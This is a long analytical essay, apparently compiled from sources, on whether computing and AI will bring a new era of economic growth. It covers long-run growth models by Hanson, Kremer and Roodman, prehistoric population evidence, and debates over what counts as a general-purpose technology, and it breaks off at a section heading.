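# Will computing drive the next great transition in human society, and will it be the last general-purpose invention?

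## Eras, inventions and the two questions

Economists and historians often divide the human past into three eras by how most people made their living: foraging, farming and industry. With each change of era, the world economy began to grow much faster. During the industrial era, several inventions, including electricity and the computer, have spread into nearly every kind of work. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do mental work people used to do, is a branch of computing that goes back to the 1950s. Some economists and technologists expect more capable AI to bring a fourth era. Others expect it to resemble electricity, which changed a great deal without starting an era of its own. If machines become able to invent, they might leave people with nothing more to invent, or they might go on to produce changes larger than any so far.

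### The three eras

Foragers lived by hunting animals and gathering wild plants. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, dates this era from about two million years ago, when there were some 10,000 human ancestors, to about 10,000 years ago, when there were some 4 million people. The population therefore doubled roughly every quarter of a million years. Technology improved very slowly. The writer Jason Crawford, in Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel*, notes that the earliest stone tools were little more than broken rocks with sharp edges, while those from the end of the stone age were precise and came in many specialised forms. Without writing or cities, a better technique spread mainly as its inventors' descendants multiplied, and it was probably lost if they died out.

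The farming era began about 10,000 years ago, when a few of those 4 million people settled down to farm. Their numbers doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast as before. But most of them stayed poor, because when harvests improved, more children survived and the larger population consumed the extra food. Economists call this the Malthusian trap.

Industry developed in Britain from the middle of the eighteenth century and then spread, as production increasingly relied on machines and energy from coal. World product, the value of everything people produce in a year, grew at an increasing rate until it was doubling about every 15 years, some sixty times as fast as under farming. For the first time, output grew faster than population over a long period, and the average person became much richer.

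The world product figures for the first two eras are reconstructions. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses estimates inferred from population, because total output roughly follows the number of people when nearly everyone lives close to subsistence. The oldest population estimates come from genetic evidence. The doubling times for foraging and farming therefore give little more than an order of magnitude, but that is enough to tell one era from another.

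### From a growth rate to a doubling time

A doubling time is how long an economy takes to double in size at its current growth rate. Each year's growth adds to the base for the next, so an economy that grows by a fraction g every year is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. It has doubled when (1 + g)^t = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For small rates, ln(1 + g) is close to g, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so the doubling time is about 69 divided by the growth rate in percent. Most people use 70 because it is easier to divide.

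At 2 percent a year, then, an economy doubles in 35 years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October 2026 that the world economy would grow by 3.1 percent that year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and 70 divided by 3.1 is about 23 years. The same division turns a doubling time back into a growth rate:

| Era | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth over a sixty-year life |
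|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 0.0003% | 0.02% |
| Farming | about 900 years | 0.08% | 5% |
| Industry, Hanson's estimate | about 15 years | 4.7% | to 16 times the size |
| Industry, at the 2026 rate | about 23 years | 3.1% | to 6 times the size |

In the farming era, the world economy grew by about the same percentage over a sixty-year lifetime as it now grows in eighteen months, so hardly anyone could have noticed the growth.

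The two rows for industry differ because Hanson fitted the 15-year doubling time to data that end in 2000, and the world economy is now growing more slowly than that implies. The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, in *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire*, estimates the value of the stock of human knowledge instead of total output. His growth rate is 0.03 percent a year from 6000 BC to AD 1500 and about 2 percent since 1870, so the doubling times are about 2,300 years and 35 years. Both are more than twice as long as Hanson's, but the ratio between them, more than sixty, is nearly the same as his.

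### Transitions and general-purpose technologies

A transition is a change from one era to another in which the long-run growth rate of the world economy rises many times over. A general-purpose technology is something else: a technology, used across most of the economy, that keeps improving and makes many further inventions possible. (Economists have a more formal definition, but this one is enough to separate the two ideas.)

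Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology. It made the light bulb and the telephone possible, and health care and trade now depend on it so heavily that trying to do without it would probably kill a catastrophic number of people, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. Farming multiplied the growth rate of the world economy by about 250, but electricity did not raise it even tenfold. Electricity arrived in an economy that was already industrial and helped it keep growing.

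The farming era had great inventions too. Crawford's list includes metalworking, the plough, watermills, ships, writing, printing and credit, and he observes that the world of 1700 was vastly more advanced than the world of 1700 BC. None of these inventions ended the era by itself. Hanson argued more generally in a 2004 essay, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, that most big changes belong to some existing era and do not raise its growth rate, and that the causes that have raised it "can be counted on the fingers of one hand."

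The steam engine was a general-purpose technology that appeared near the start of the industrial era, but historians disagree about how much it contributed to that transition on its own. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced a change on that scale. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with changes in society. A general-purpose technology may therefore help bring about a transition, or its whole history may fall within one era.

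Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish between AI that permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war, AI that changes most of life, as electricity did, and AI that has as much effect as the agricultural or industrial revolution. If AI matches electricity, it will be one of the most important inventions in history, but it will not have caused a transition.

### Computing, and what AI can do in late 2026

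Computing means electronic computers, the software that runs on them and the networks that join them, which is roughly what economists call information technology. It includes AI because AI systems are software. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise define AI as a set of computational techniques for making machines behave intelligently.

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, however, considers AI likely to be a general-purpose technology in its own right, distinct from the computers and networks of the late twentieth century, and also a new method of invention, meaning a technique that raises the rate at which people invent other things. If AI is a separate technology, computing already has a successor and cannot be the last general-purpose technology, so the classification alone would settle the question. Counting AI as part of computing, at least for now, keeps the question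 open.

The leading AI systems of late 2026 can operate a computer much as an office worker does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, does research on the web, analyses scientific data, and builds a website and checks that it works. It scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI says the model has also helped solve long-open problems in mathematics.

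METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by this measure, recent models finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. This is a doubling in task difficulty, not economic output. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

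The same systems are weaker where success is a matter of judgment, so people are still needed to decide what to study and whether the results are good. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. METR (2026) judged, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

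### Two questions, and three meanings of "last"

Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, regards AI as the best candidate to drive the next transition, because it could do for mental work what engines did for physical work. He thinks a fourth era that followed the pattern of the first three would eventually bring sustained growth of 10 percent a year or more, a doubling time of seven years or less. Ten percent is only about three times the present rate, whereas growth rose sixtyfold with industry, so it is debatable whether this would count as a new era. Hanson extrapolates from past jumps between growth modes (his term for eras) and arrives at doubling times of weeks. Kishtainy is more doubtful, because much of the economy is physical and a machine that took it over would have to cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. World growth, at 3.1 percent, does not yet look like the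 start of a new era on any of these accounts.

The second question is whether anything comparable will follow. In a 2004 essay, Hanson asks, "are we in the last mode, or will there be more?" This question remains even if computing turns out to be like electricity and does not drive the next transition, because something else still might.

Claims that AI will be the last invention run together at least three different ideas:

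- It could be the last invention that humans make, because machines do the inventing from then on. The mathematician I. J. Good had this in mind in the 1960s when he wrote about machines that design better machines.
- It could be the last general-purpose technology, so that nobody, human or machine, ever again comes up with something that spreads through the whole economy and makes many other inventions possible.
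- It could cause the last transition, after which the growth rate of the world economy never again rises many times over.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If machines take over all research next century, humans will have made their last invention, but the machines may produce a dozen new general-purpose technologies, which may or may not start a new era. Electricity and the computer, for example, are general-purpose technologies that both arrived during the industrial era without starting a new one.

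Conversely, the last general-purpose technology could be in use long before the transition that depends on it, if that transition needs a bigger economy. Hanson suggests that an economy may have to be large or dense enough before it can grow in a faster way, as farming may have had to wait until there were enough foragers.

Growth could continue even after invention ends. Crawford considers an economy in which machines do all the work and have reached the best technology the laws of physics allow. Research stops because there is nothing left to find, and the growth rate stops rising, but the economy keeps doubling at a steady pace for as long as it can accumulate capital.

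## What counts as a transition: the record of long-run growth

The claim that farming and industry each raised the long-run growth rate many times over rests on estimates of world product from long before anyone recorded output. Two kinds of model fit those estimates. In one, history is a series of eras, and the growth rate jumps from each era to the next. In the other, growth has accelerated throughout history, and the eras are bumps on a single curve.

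### Estimating the output of prehistory

Economists estimate early world product by multiplying population by a near-subsistence income. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts this income at $400 per person a year at 1990 prices. With 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC, that gives a world product of $1.6 billion. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion, 46,000 times as much.

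The population figures are weak. China and Rome took censuses, but for most places and dates demographers estimate population from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. They have also largely copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one much-used set of estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BC, to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman adopts margins of error of ±1 percent for the year 2000, ±25 percent for 1700, ±75 percent for AD 1 and ±100 percent for 10,000 BC.

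There is even less evidence about population before 10,000 BC. Hanson rejected the usual figures as "forty year old speculations" and instead used estimates of about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman doubts both. The first comes from genetic evidence, which counts only the ancestors of people alive today. The second seems to contain an error, since the land area and population density in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million people. Hanson's growth rate for the whole foraging era depends on these two estimates and the one for 10,000 BC.

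Estimates of income per person are also disputed. DeLong, whose series Hanson used, noticed that faster population growth went with higher incomes between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, and he projected that relation back to prehistory. Roodman objects that the relation comes from a period when countries were escaping subsistence, so it may not hold for the millennia before anyone had escaped it. DeLong also added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no such allowance for earlier centuries.

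### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson tried to describe 54 data points, covering two million years, with a handful of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. His simpler model adds the modes together. Every mode is present from the start, and each in turn becomes the largest because it grows faster than the ones before. Four modes fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best smoothly accelerating curve he tried had an average error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004.

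The four growth modes have doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first, second and fourth correspond to foraging, farming and industry, but Hanson could not find a natural meaning for the 58-year mode, which dominates from 1730 to 1903. It seems to be there only because industry arrived more gradually than a sum of the other three modes allows.

He therefore preferred a model with three modes and a more flexible way of joining them:

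C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and the power a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. When a is 1, C is the plain sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is the larger of x and y, so the growth rate jumps when y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, the change is extremely slow.

Differentiating the formula shows why. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, and the weight on the new mode is y^a / (x^a + y^a). That weight is one half when the modes are equal in size. It takes about 4.4 / (a × the difference between the two growth rates) to climb from 10 to 90 percent, so halving a doubles the length of the transition.

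| Era | Doubling time | Becomes the larger mode | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world product | Power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson measured the speed-up for foraging against the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He treated this growth, which was not economic, as the process that came before human expansion.

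With these values, the change to farming takes about 2,400 years, which is less than three of farming's doubling times. The change to industry takes about 430 years, which is nearly 70 of industry's doubling times. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farming was a substitute for hunting, because it competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry complemented farming, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms.

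The 6.3-year doubling time in the table is much shorter than the 15 years usually quoted for industry, because in this model the industrial transition is only half finished in 2020 and growth should still be rising. The formula gives growth of nearly 6 percent a year for 2026, eventually rising to more than 11 percent. The IMF's forecast for 2026 is 3.1 percent, and adjusting for quality as generously as DeLong does would add only about 0.7 percentage points. On this evidence, the plain sum, with its constant 15-year doubling time, is closer to the world economy since 2000 than the model Hanson preferred, though its growth is also too fast.

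The plain sum also did better when Hanson fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for 2000 with what happened. The plain sum forecast 35-fold growth over the century and the preferred model 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred model's forecast was too low because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition at about 2060. But its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years he got with all the data. He concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

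That conclusion is reasonable, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Hanson chose the form of the models after seeing the whole series. And if DeLong's quality adjustment is spread evenly over the two centuries, the adjustment itself accounts for about a factor of two in the 37.

### A doubling time of weeks

Hanson then asked what the next transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In his example, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

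The forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. With the plain sum, the same reasoning gives anything from 0.05 years (about 18 days) to 4 years. This is close to the range of one month to four years that Hanson (1998) had announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list. The precise figure in weeks came with the new formula. In the abstract of what appears to be a later version of the paper, Hanson is again less precise, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days, not years.

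Hanson's dates for the next transition vary more. If each era multiplies world product by a similar factor before the next one replaces it, the preferred model puts the transition in 1976 or 1996, but none happened then. When he counted a mode's growth only while that mode dominated, he got 2067 and 2075. Comparisons with the era of brain growth gave 2072 and 2120.

### Growth that speeds up smoothly

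The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that one process could explain the whole record. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. Growth should then quicken as the economy gets larger:

g = s·y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate.

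If B is above zero, output becomes infinite at a definite date, a result mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. When dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), y^(−B) falls at a constant rate of sB, so it reaches zero, at which point y is infinite. This takes 1/(B·g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate.

Counting doublings gives the same result. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If B is 0.55, that is 68 percent as long, and the series 1 + 0.68 + 0.68² + … adds up to about 3.2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 3.2 times the length of the first one. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the total has no limit.

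Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960 and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and then fell by half, as Roodman recounts in an article for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

Kremer's estimates of B, for population, were between about 1.0 and 1.2. Roodman thought the method was flawed because it did not account for how a shock in one decade alters growth in all later decades. He built a model in which random shocks, such as a plague or an early invention, arrive at every moment and affect later growth. The model gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, when fitted to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories it simulates. Those histories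 differ widely. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000.

Half the simulations that start from the actual economy of 2019 reach infinity by 2047. Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data could explain this by shrinking or inflating every figure according to its margin of error. B moved only between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date between 2050 and 2043. Switching to DeLong's figures, with data up to 2000, made a bigger difference and moved the median date to 2022.

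Roodman reads the singularity as a sign that the equation stops holding because it leaves out something that matters when growth is fast, such as limits on energy and materials. He does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the same feedback drove output to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only when economists assume that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate. If every input depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or collapses.

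Roodman's model still fits the last two hundred years poorly. He refitted it repeatedly, each time using only the data before a given date, and compared the next figure with the forecast. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, which suggests that industry did break with the past. The figures since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. A curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 should have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged under 4 percent since 2000. Starting from the 3.1 percent growth forecast for 2026, the same B puts the singularity in the 2080s.

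Roodman's curve and Hanson's preferred model differ on the shape of history, but both wrongly imply that growth should be speeding up now and already be close to twice its actual rate.

### Jumps or a curve

Everyone in this debate accepts that the growth rate rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution, but they disagree about the thousands of years before it. Kremer argues that the rate was already rising slowly, while the rival view is that it was roughly flat, or at least had no steady trend.

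Garfinkel therefore tested Kremer's equation on preindustrial population data. He started in 10,000 BC and added later dates one by one, and found that B was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. B was positive when he gave longer intervals more weight, but that result depended mostly on one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began.

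Adding data from the industrial period does not help to choose between the views. Garfinkel gives the example of an economy that does not grow before 1700 and grows by 2 percent a year afterwards. Its growth rate jumps once, with no gradual acceleration, yet the regression would still give a B above zero.

Garfinkel leans towards a jump for reasons beyond the growth figures. Industry began in Britain, while China, which was similarly advanced and had something like 30 times as many people, saw little technical progress in the same period. This is not what one would expect if population drives invention. Pre-industrial economies also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which may have limited growth until coal came into use. But Garfinkel is not convinced by Hanson's smooth exponentials either. He suspects that growth within each era was irregular and stayed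 below some rough maximum, and that evolution and climate explain most of the changes in the number of foragers.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly argued against a B of exactly 1, although any positive B leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted the point, which is fair because an interval from −0.2 to 0.5 excludes 1 but lies mostly above zero. Roodman also objected that people on both sides judged by eye which model fits better, without saying how large or how independent the errors should be. He was willing to believe that growth comes in episodes, but he did not think this implied a calmer future, since Hanson's episodes lead to a doubling time of weeks.

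Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, also replied that a model with three exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth rose over centuries rather than at one date. Garfinkel answered that a jump in one country would look gradual in world totals as it spread to others, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas increased populations in those same centuries.

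They mostly agree about the older data. Christiano conceded that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to erase the apparent acceleration between prehistory and the Middle Ages, and that the real error could easily be larger. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, likewise calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The figures before 1700 are too poor to show whether the shift to industrial growth was gradual or abrupt.

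### Did farmers multiply faster than foragers?

Archaeologists have evidence that does not come from the old population tables. They collect radiocarbon dates for charcoal, bones and other remains in a region and add them up, allowing for the uncertainty of each, to get a curve of relative population. This method assumes that more people leave more remains.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) compiled such results for foragers in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* In Wyoming and Colorado the population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, and Australia's grew at the same rate over the last 5,000 years. That rate is more than a hundred times Hanson's rate for the foraging era and half his rate for farming. *A model of long-term population growth*, a 2024 study of Argentina, notes that archaeologists have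 found long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent since the last ice age, whether people farmed or not.

If so, part of the speed-up that Hanson attributes to farming may have come from a warmer climate. But foragers cannot have grown at this rate for much longer, because a population growing 0.04 percent a year becomes 16 times as large in 7,000 years and nearly 500 million times as large in 50,000.

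Tallavaara and Jørgensen doubt that radiocarbon curves record how fast foragers actually multiplied. Most of the recent forager groups in their comparison grew by 1 to 2 percent a year. At those rates, a hundred people would become billions within about two thousand years, so crashes must have cancelled the growth. Tax records show one such crash among the Sámi, who were still hunting in northern Scandinavia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. In one region their numbers rose quickly and then collapsed between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of hunger and scarce game.

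To see whether archaeologists could detect such swings, the two researchers simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and drew 5,000 radiocarbon dates from it. The curve showed only the long-run average. They conclude that, over the long run, the number of foragers followed how many people the land could feed. If they are right, foraging had no characteristic growth rate, and the 224,000-year doubling time is an average over many booms, crashes and changes of climate.

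The evidence that farming brought a surge in population is much better. Cemeteries hold a higher proportion of young skeletons after farming arrives, a sign of more births, according to *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites an estimate, based on 200 cemeteries, that the number of children per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that radiocarbon dates show a marked increase in population in the central Mediterranean when farming began there about 8,100 years ago.

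But that increase peaked after about 600 years. Birth and death rates generally moved back towards balance within a few centuries, according to *A model of long-term population growth*. Farming populations also declined at times. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* describes repeated population booms and busts in Europe during the farming millennia.

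A single surge raises population but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, so by itself it would not make farming a transition. Farmers would have needed a steady supply of further improvements, such as new crops, ploughs and irrigation. *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (Freeman, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) does attribute growth over thousands of years to innovations in what populations could produce. Population certainly grew fast in the farming era compared with two million years of foraging, but it may have grown only about twice as fast as it did among foragers in the same warm climate, which would not be enough to count as a transition.

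### What two or three cases can support

Industry is thus the only transition with strong evidence. Farming is probably a second. Hanson counts a third, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, but these are different kinds of quantity.

Hanson's forecast also assumes that the next speed-up will come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Even if it does, a few cases are weak evidence about the next. The chance that a new draw falls between the smallest and largest of n earlier ones is (n − 1)/(n + 1). With all three of Hanson's cases, a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks therefore has no better than an even chance. Leaving out the brain-growth comparison reduces the cases to two and the chance to one in three.

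We also cannot tell from the record how likely another transition is. Every past era ended in a transition, because historians use transitions to mark where eras end, and the present era is not over. So there could not yet be an example of an era that lasted for good. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps should put the probability of at least one more above 50 percent, but he adds that the figure depends on what one believed beforehand.

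The date of the next transition is the least certain part of the forecast. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most of its readers will be dead before anyone can check it. Christiano suggests measuring the wait in doublings of the economy instead of years, so that faster growth should bring the next transition sooner. By that measure a transition could come within decades, but the industrial era has already gone through more doublings than either era before it.

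The growth rate of one era has been a poor guide to the next. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed that growth would continue at the rate of the previous thousand years would have seemed cautious but been wrong by a factor of dozens. Two centuries of growth at a few percent a year are therefore weak evidence that growth will stay at that rate. Whether computing could change it depends on how machines affect production and invention, and the growth record contains almost no evidence about that.

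## What makes a technology general-purpose

The histories of individual technologies contain some of the evidence about production and invention that totals for world product lack. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave economists a common way to study these histories in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?*, a 1992 working paper published in a journal in 1995. They divided the economy into a sector that makes a core technology and the many sectors that apply it, so the benefits can arrive late or unevenly. Most earlier growth models had treated technology as a single number that multiplied the output of labour and capital. In those models, better technology had to raise productivity at once, as Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey note in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*.

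### The feedback between a technology and its users

When a chip maker releases a faster microchip, for example, research in the industries that use chips becomes more productive, because the same design effort now produces a better phone, car or hospital scanner. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, quoted in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), call this an innovational complementarity. The industries therefore spend more on designing products around the chip. Those products increase the demand for chips, and the larger market makes it worth developing the next one.

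A simplified version of the model gives an idea of how much the loop can add. Let z be the quality of the core technology and T the level of technology in the sectors that apply it, and suppose that each responds to the other in a straight line:

z = a + bT

T = c + dz

If a discovery raises z by 1, T rises by d, which raises z by a further bd, and so on. The total rise in z is 1 + bd + (bd)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − bd) as long as bd is less than 1. If b and d are both 0.8, an initial rise of 1 in z leads to a total rise of about 2.8.

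The makers and users of a general-purpose technology both invest too little in research because neither group receives the whole benefit of its work. Suppose a new chip would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of five industries, or $150 million in total. If the buyers keep half of that value, the chip maker gets only $75 million and does not develop the chip. An industry that redesigns its products around the chip has the same problem, since part of the gain goes to the chip maker through higher prices and sales. The industries also depend on one another. When carmakers buy more chips, they help pay for a better chip that scanner makers will also use, but carmakers have no reason to take that benefit into account.

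Underinvestment by either side also discourages the other from investing. If b and d fall from 0.8 to 0.6 because firms keep less of the gain, the same initial improvement grows to only about 1.6. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that an economy of separate firms will produce too little innovation, too late. Public money helped to develop most of the general-purpose technologies in which the United States is now competitive, which fits their conclusion.

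An invention that does not set off such a loop can still be valuable, but its effect on growth fades. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it. Once the market was saturated, productivity stayed higher, but the light bulb stopped adding to growth. A general-purpose technology contributes for longer because it leads to a stream of other inventions, each with its own period of adoption.

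### Six characteristics

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, use Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria of wide use, improvement and further invention, but add that most technologies meet them to some degree, so the difference between a general-purpose technology and any other is one of degree. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey agree, but they try to mark off the extreme end of the range more precisely with six characteristics:

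1. The technology develops together with a cluster of others that support it. Engineers use computers, for example, to design the chips that go into better computers.
2. It makes possible many inventions that are not part of it, and these lead to more. Electricity made the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.
3. Some of those inventions change the structure of the economy, and often of society and politics as well, as social media have.
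4. It has no close substitutes. Most things that run on electricity could not run on anything else.
5. It has many applications, either because it has many uses, like electricity, or because it has one use that most of the economy needs, like railways.
6. It starts out crude, often with few uses, and develops over a long time. The electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, but no particular year marks the change.

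Their short definition of a general-purpose technology is a technology, or closely related group of technologies, that most of the economy uses, that improves in its own right, and that enables "a cascade of further inventions and innovations" in many industries. They also offer a narrower version that requires many different uses, but they prefer the broader one because it lets them study railways and printing alongside electricity.

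Neither version mentions growth, but Jovanovic and Rousseau call a technology general-purpose only if it is important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues object that this settles by definition whether general-purpose technologies affect the whole economy. If a technology counts only when it has had that effect, nobody can ask why some widespread technologies have it and others do not.

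### Hard cases

The main example Bekar and colleagues give is the laser. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, often for things that would be impossible without them, yet lasers did not disrupt the economy. Bekar and colleagues explain this by how easily lasers fitted into existing workplaces and institutions. A shop could install a laser scanner at the till without moving to another building or reorganising its staff. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with their third characteristic, because a technology that needed no major change in the structure of the economy is a doubtful example of one that transformed it.

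The three-masted sailing ship had essentially one use, carrying freight, passengers, guns and letters across oceans. From the sixteenth century it made worldwide trade practical, moved Europe's commercial centre from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic coast and made overseas colonies possible. Merchants who had to raise large sums for risky voyages developed joint-stock companies and marine insurance, which other businesses then adopted. The ship also contributed to the development of electrical technology. The angle between compass north and true north changed as Columbus crossed the Atlantic, and this navigational problem encouraged the study of magnetism. In 1600 William Gilbert proposed that the earth is a giant magnet, an early step towards the dynamo.

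Mokyr (2006), reviewing an earlier book by the same three economists, doubted that ships and printing presses belong in the same category as electricity. He argued that electric power and microprocessors go directly into making many other goods, while a ship or a press produces one final product, even if customers can use that product in many ways. He also asked why the list left out screws, ball bearings and pulleys, which go into almost every machine. The broader definition addresses his objection about ships only by stipulation. Bekar and colleagues have a better answer about screws, that for each use another fastening would work nearly as well.

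In 2011 the economic historian Alexander Field pointed out that an invention can have many uses and hardly matter, like the felt-tipped pen, or have one use and matter a great deal, like the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Neither is general-purpose under the definition used by Bekar and colleagues, because a pencil or ballpoint can usually replace the pen, and the gin has too narrow a use, however much it raised productivity. Bekar and colleagues accept that the gin was important, since they do not claim that only general-purpose technologies matter. Field's examples therefore do not refute their definition, but they are a good reason not to use "general-purpose" to mean "important".

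Bekar and colleagues classify calculus as a general-purpose principle rather than a technology, even though it has more applications than almost any machine. A technology is the knowledge of how to carry out a particular valuable activity, such as making a lever. A principle, such as the Greek idea of mechanical advantage, helps people develop many technologies. Biologists understood the principle of the genetic code but could not do much with it until they had enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen point and methods for separating and rejoining the pieces, which turned the principle into biotechnology. Mokyr found the distinction useful, although he thought reasonable people could disagree about how to classify mechanisation, which the book counts as a principle.

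### Do steam, electricity and computers form one class?

More fundamentally, Field questioned whether the histories of steam, electricity and computers are similar enough to put them in one category and draw general lessons from it. Bekar and colleagues reply that any theory leaves out differences. Economists group very different firms together as monopolies because this helps explain how they set prices, though not how they run their offices. Steam, electricity and computers share the six characteristics, and models that include such a class can represent things that models with a single number for technology cannot.

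This is a good defence of the category as a tool for building models. It does less to justify forecasts, because they depend on general-purpose technologies behaving alike over time, which Field doubted.

Economists also disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Some recognise only steam, electricity and perhaps computing since the Industrial Revolution, while Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought there was a handful in every period. Bekar and colleagues favour the larger number, partly because they want to study how such technologies compete and combine, and have listed 24 since the beginnings of farming. David and Wright had already complained about the length of such lists in 1999. They suspected that history had not been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and that some entries were parts of larger breakthroughs. Whether a long gap between general-purpose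 technologies would be alarming or normal therefore depends on which count is used.

There is also no agreed statistical test for whether a technology is general-purpose. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent records to check whether electricity, which everyone counts as general-purpose, fits the usual definitions. They concluded that it does not, because later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of fields than those citing chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues answer that a patent for a washing machine or a radio need not cite the invention of electric power, and that the data left out computers and communications. They are right that patents miss most of electricity's influence. But they also hold that evidence can prove that a technology is general-purpose and can hardly ever prove that it is not, except for something as limited as a pen, which makes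 their classification difficult to check.

### Steam took eighty years

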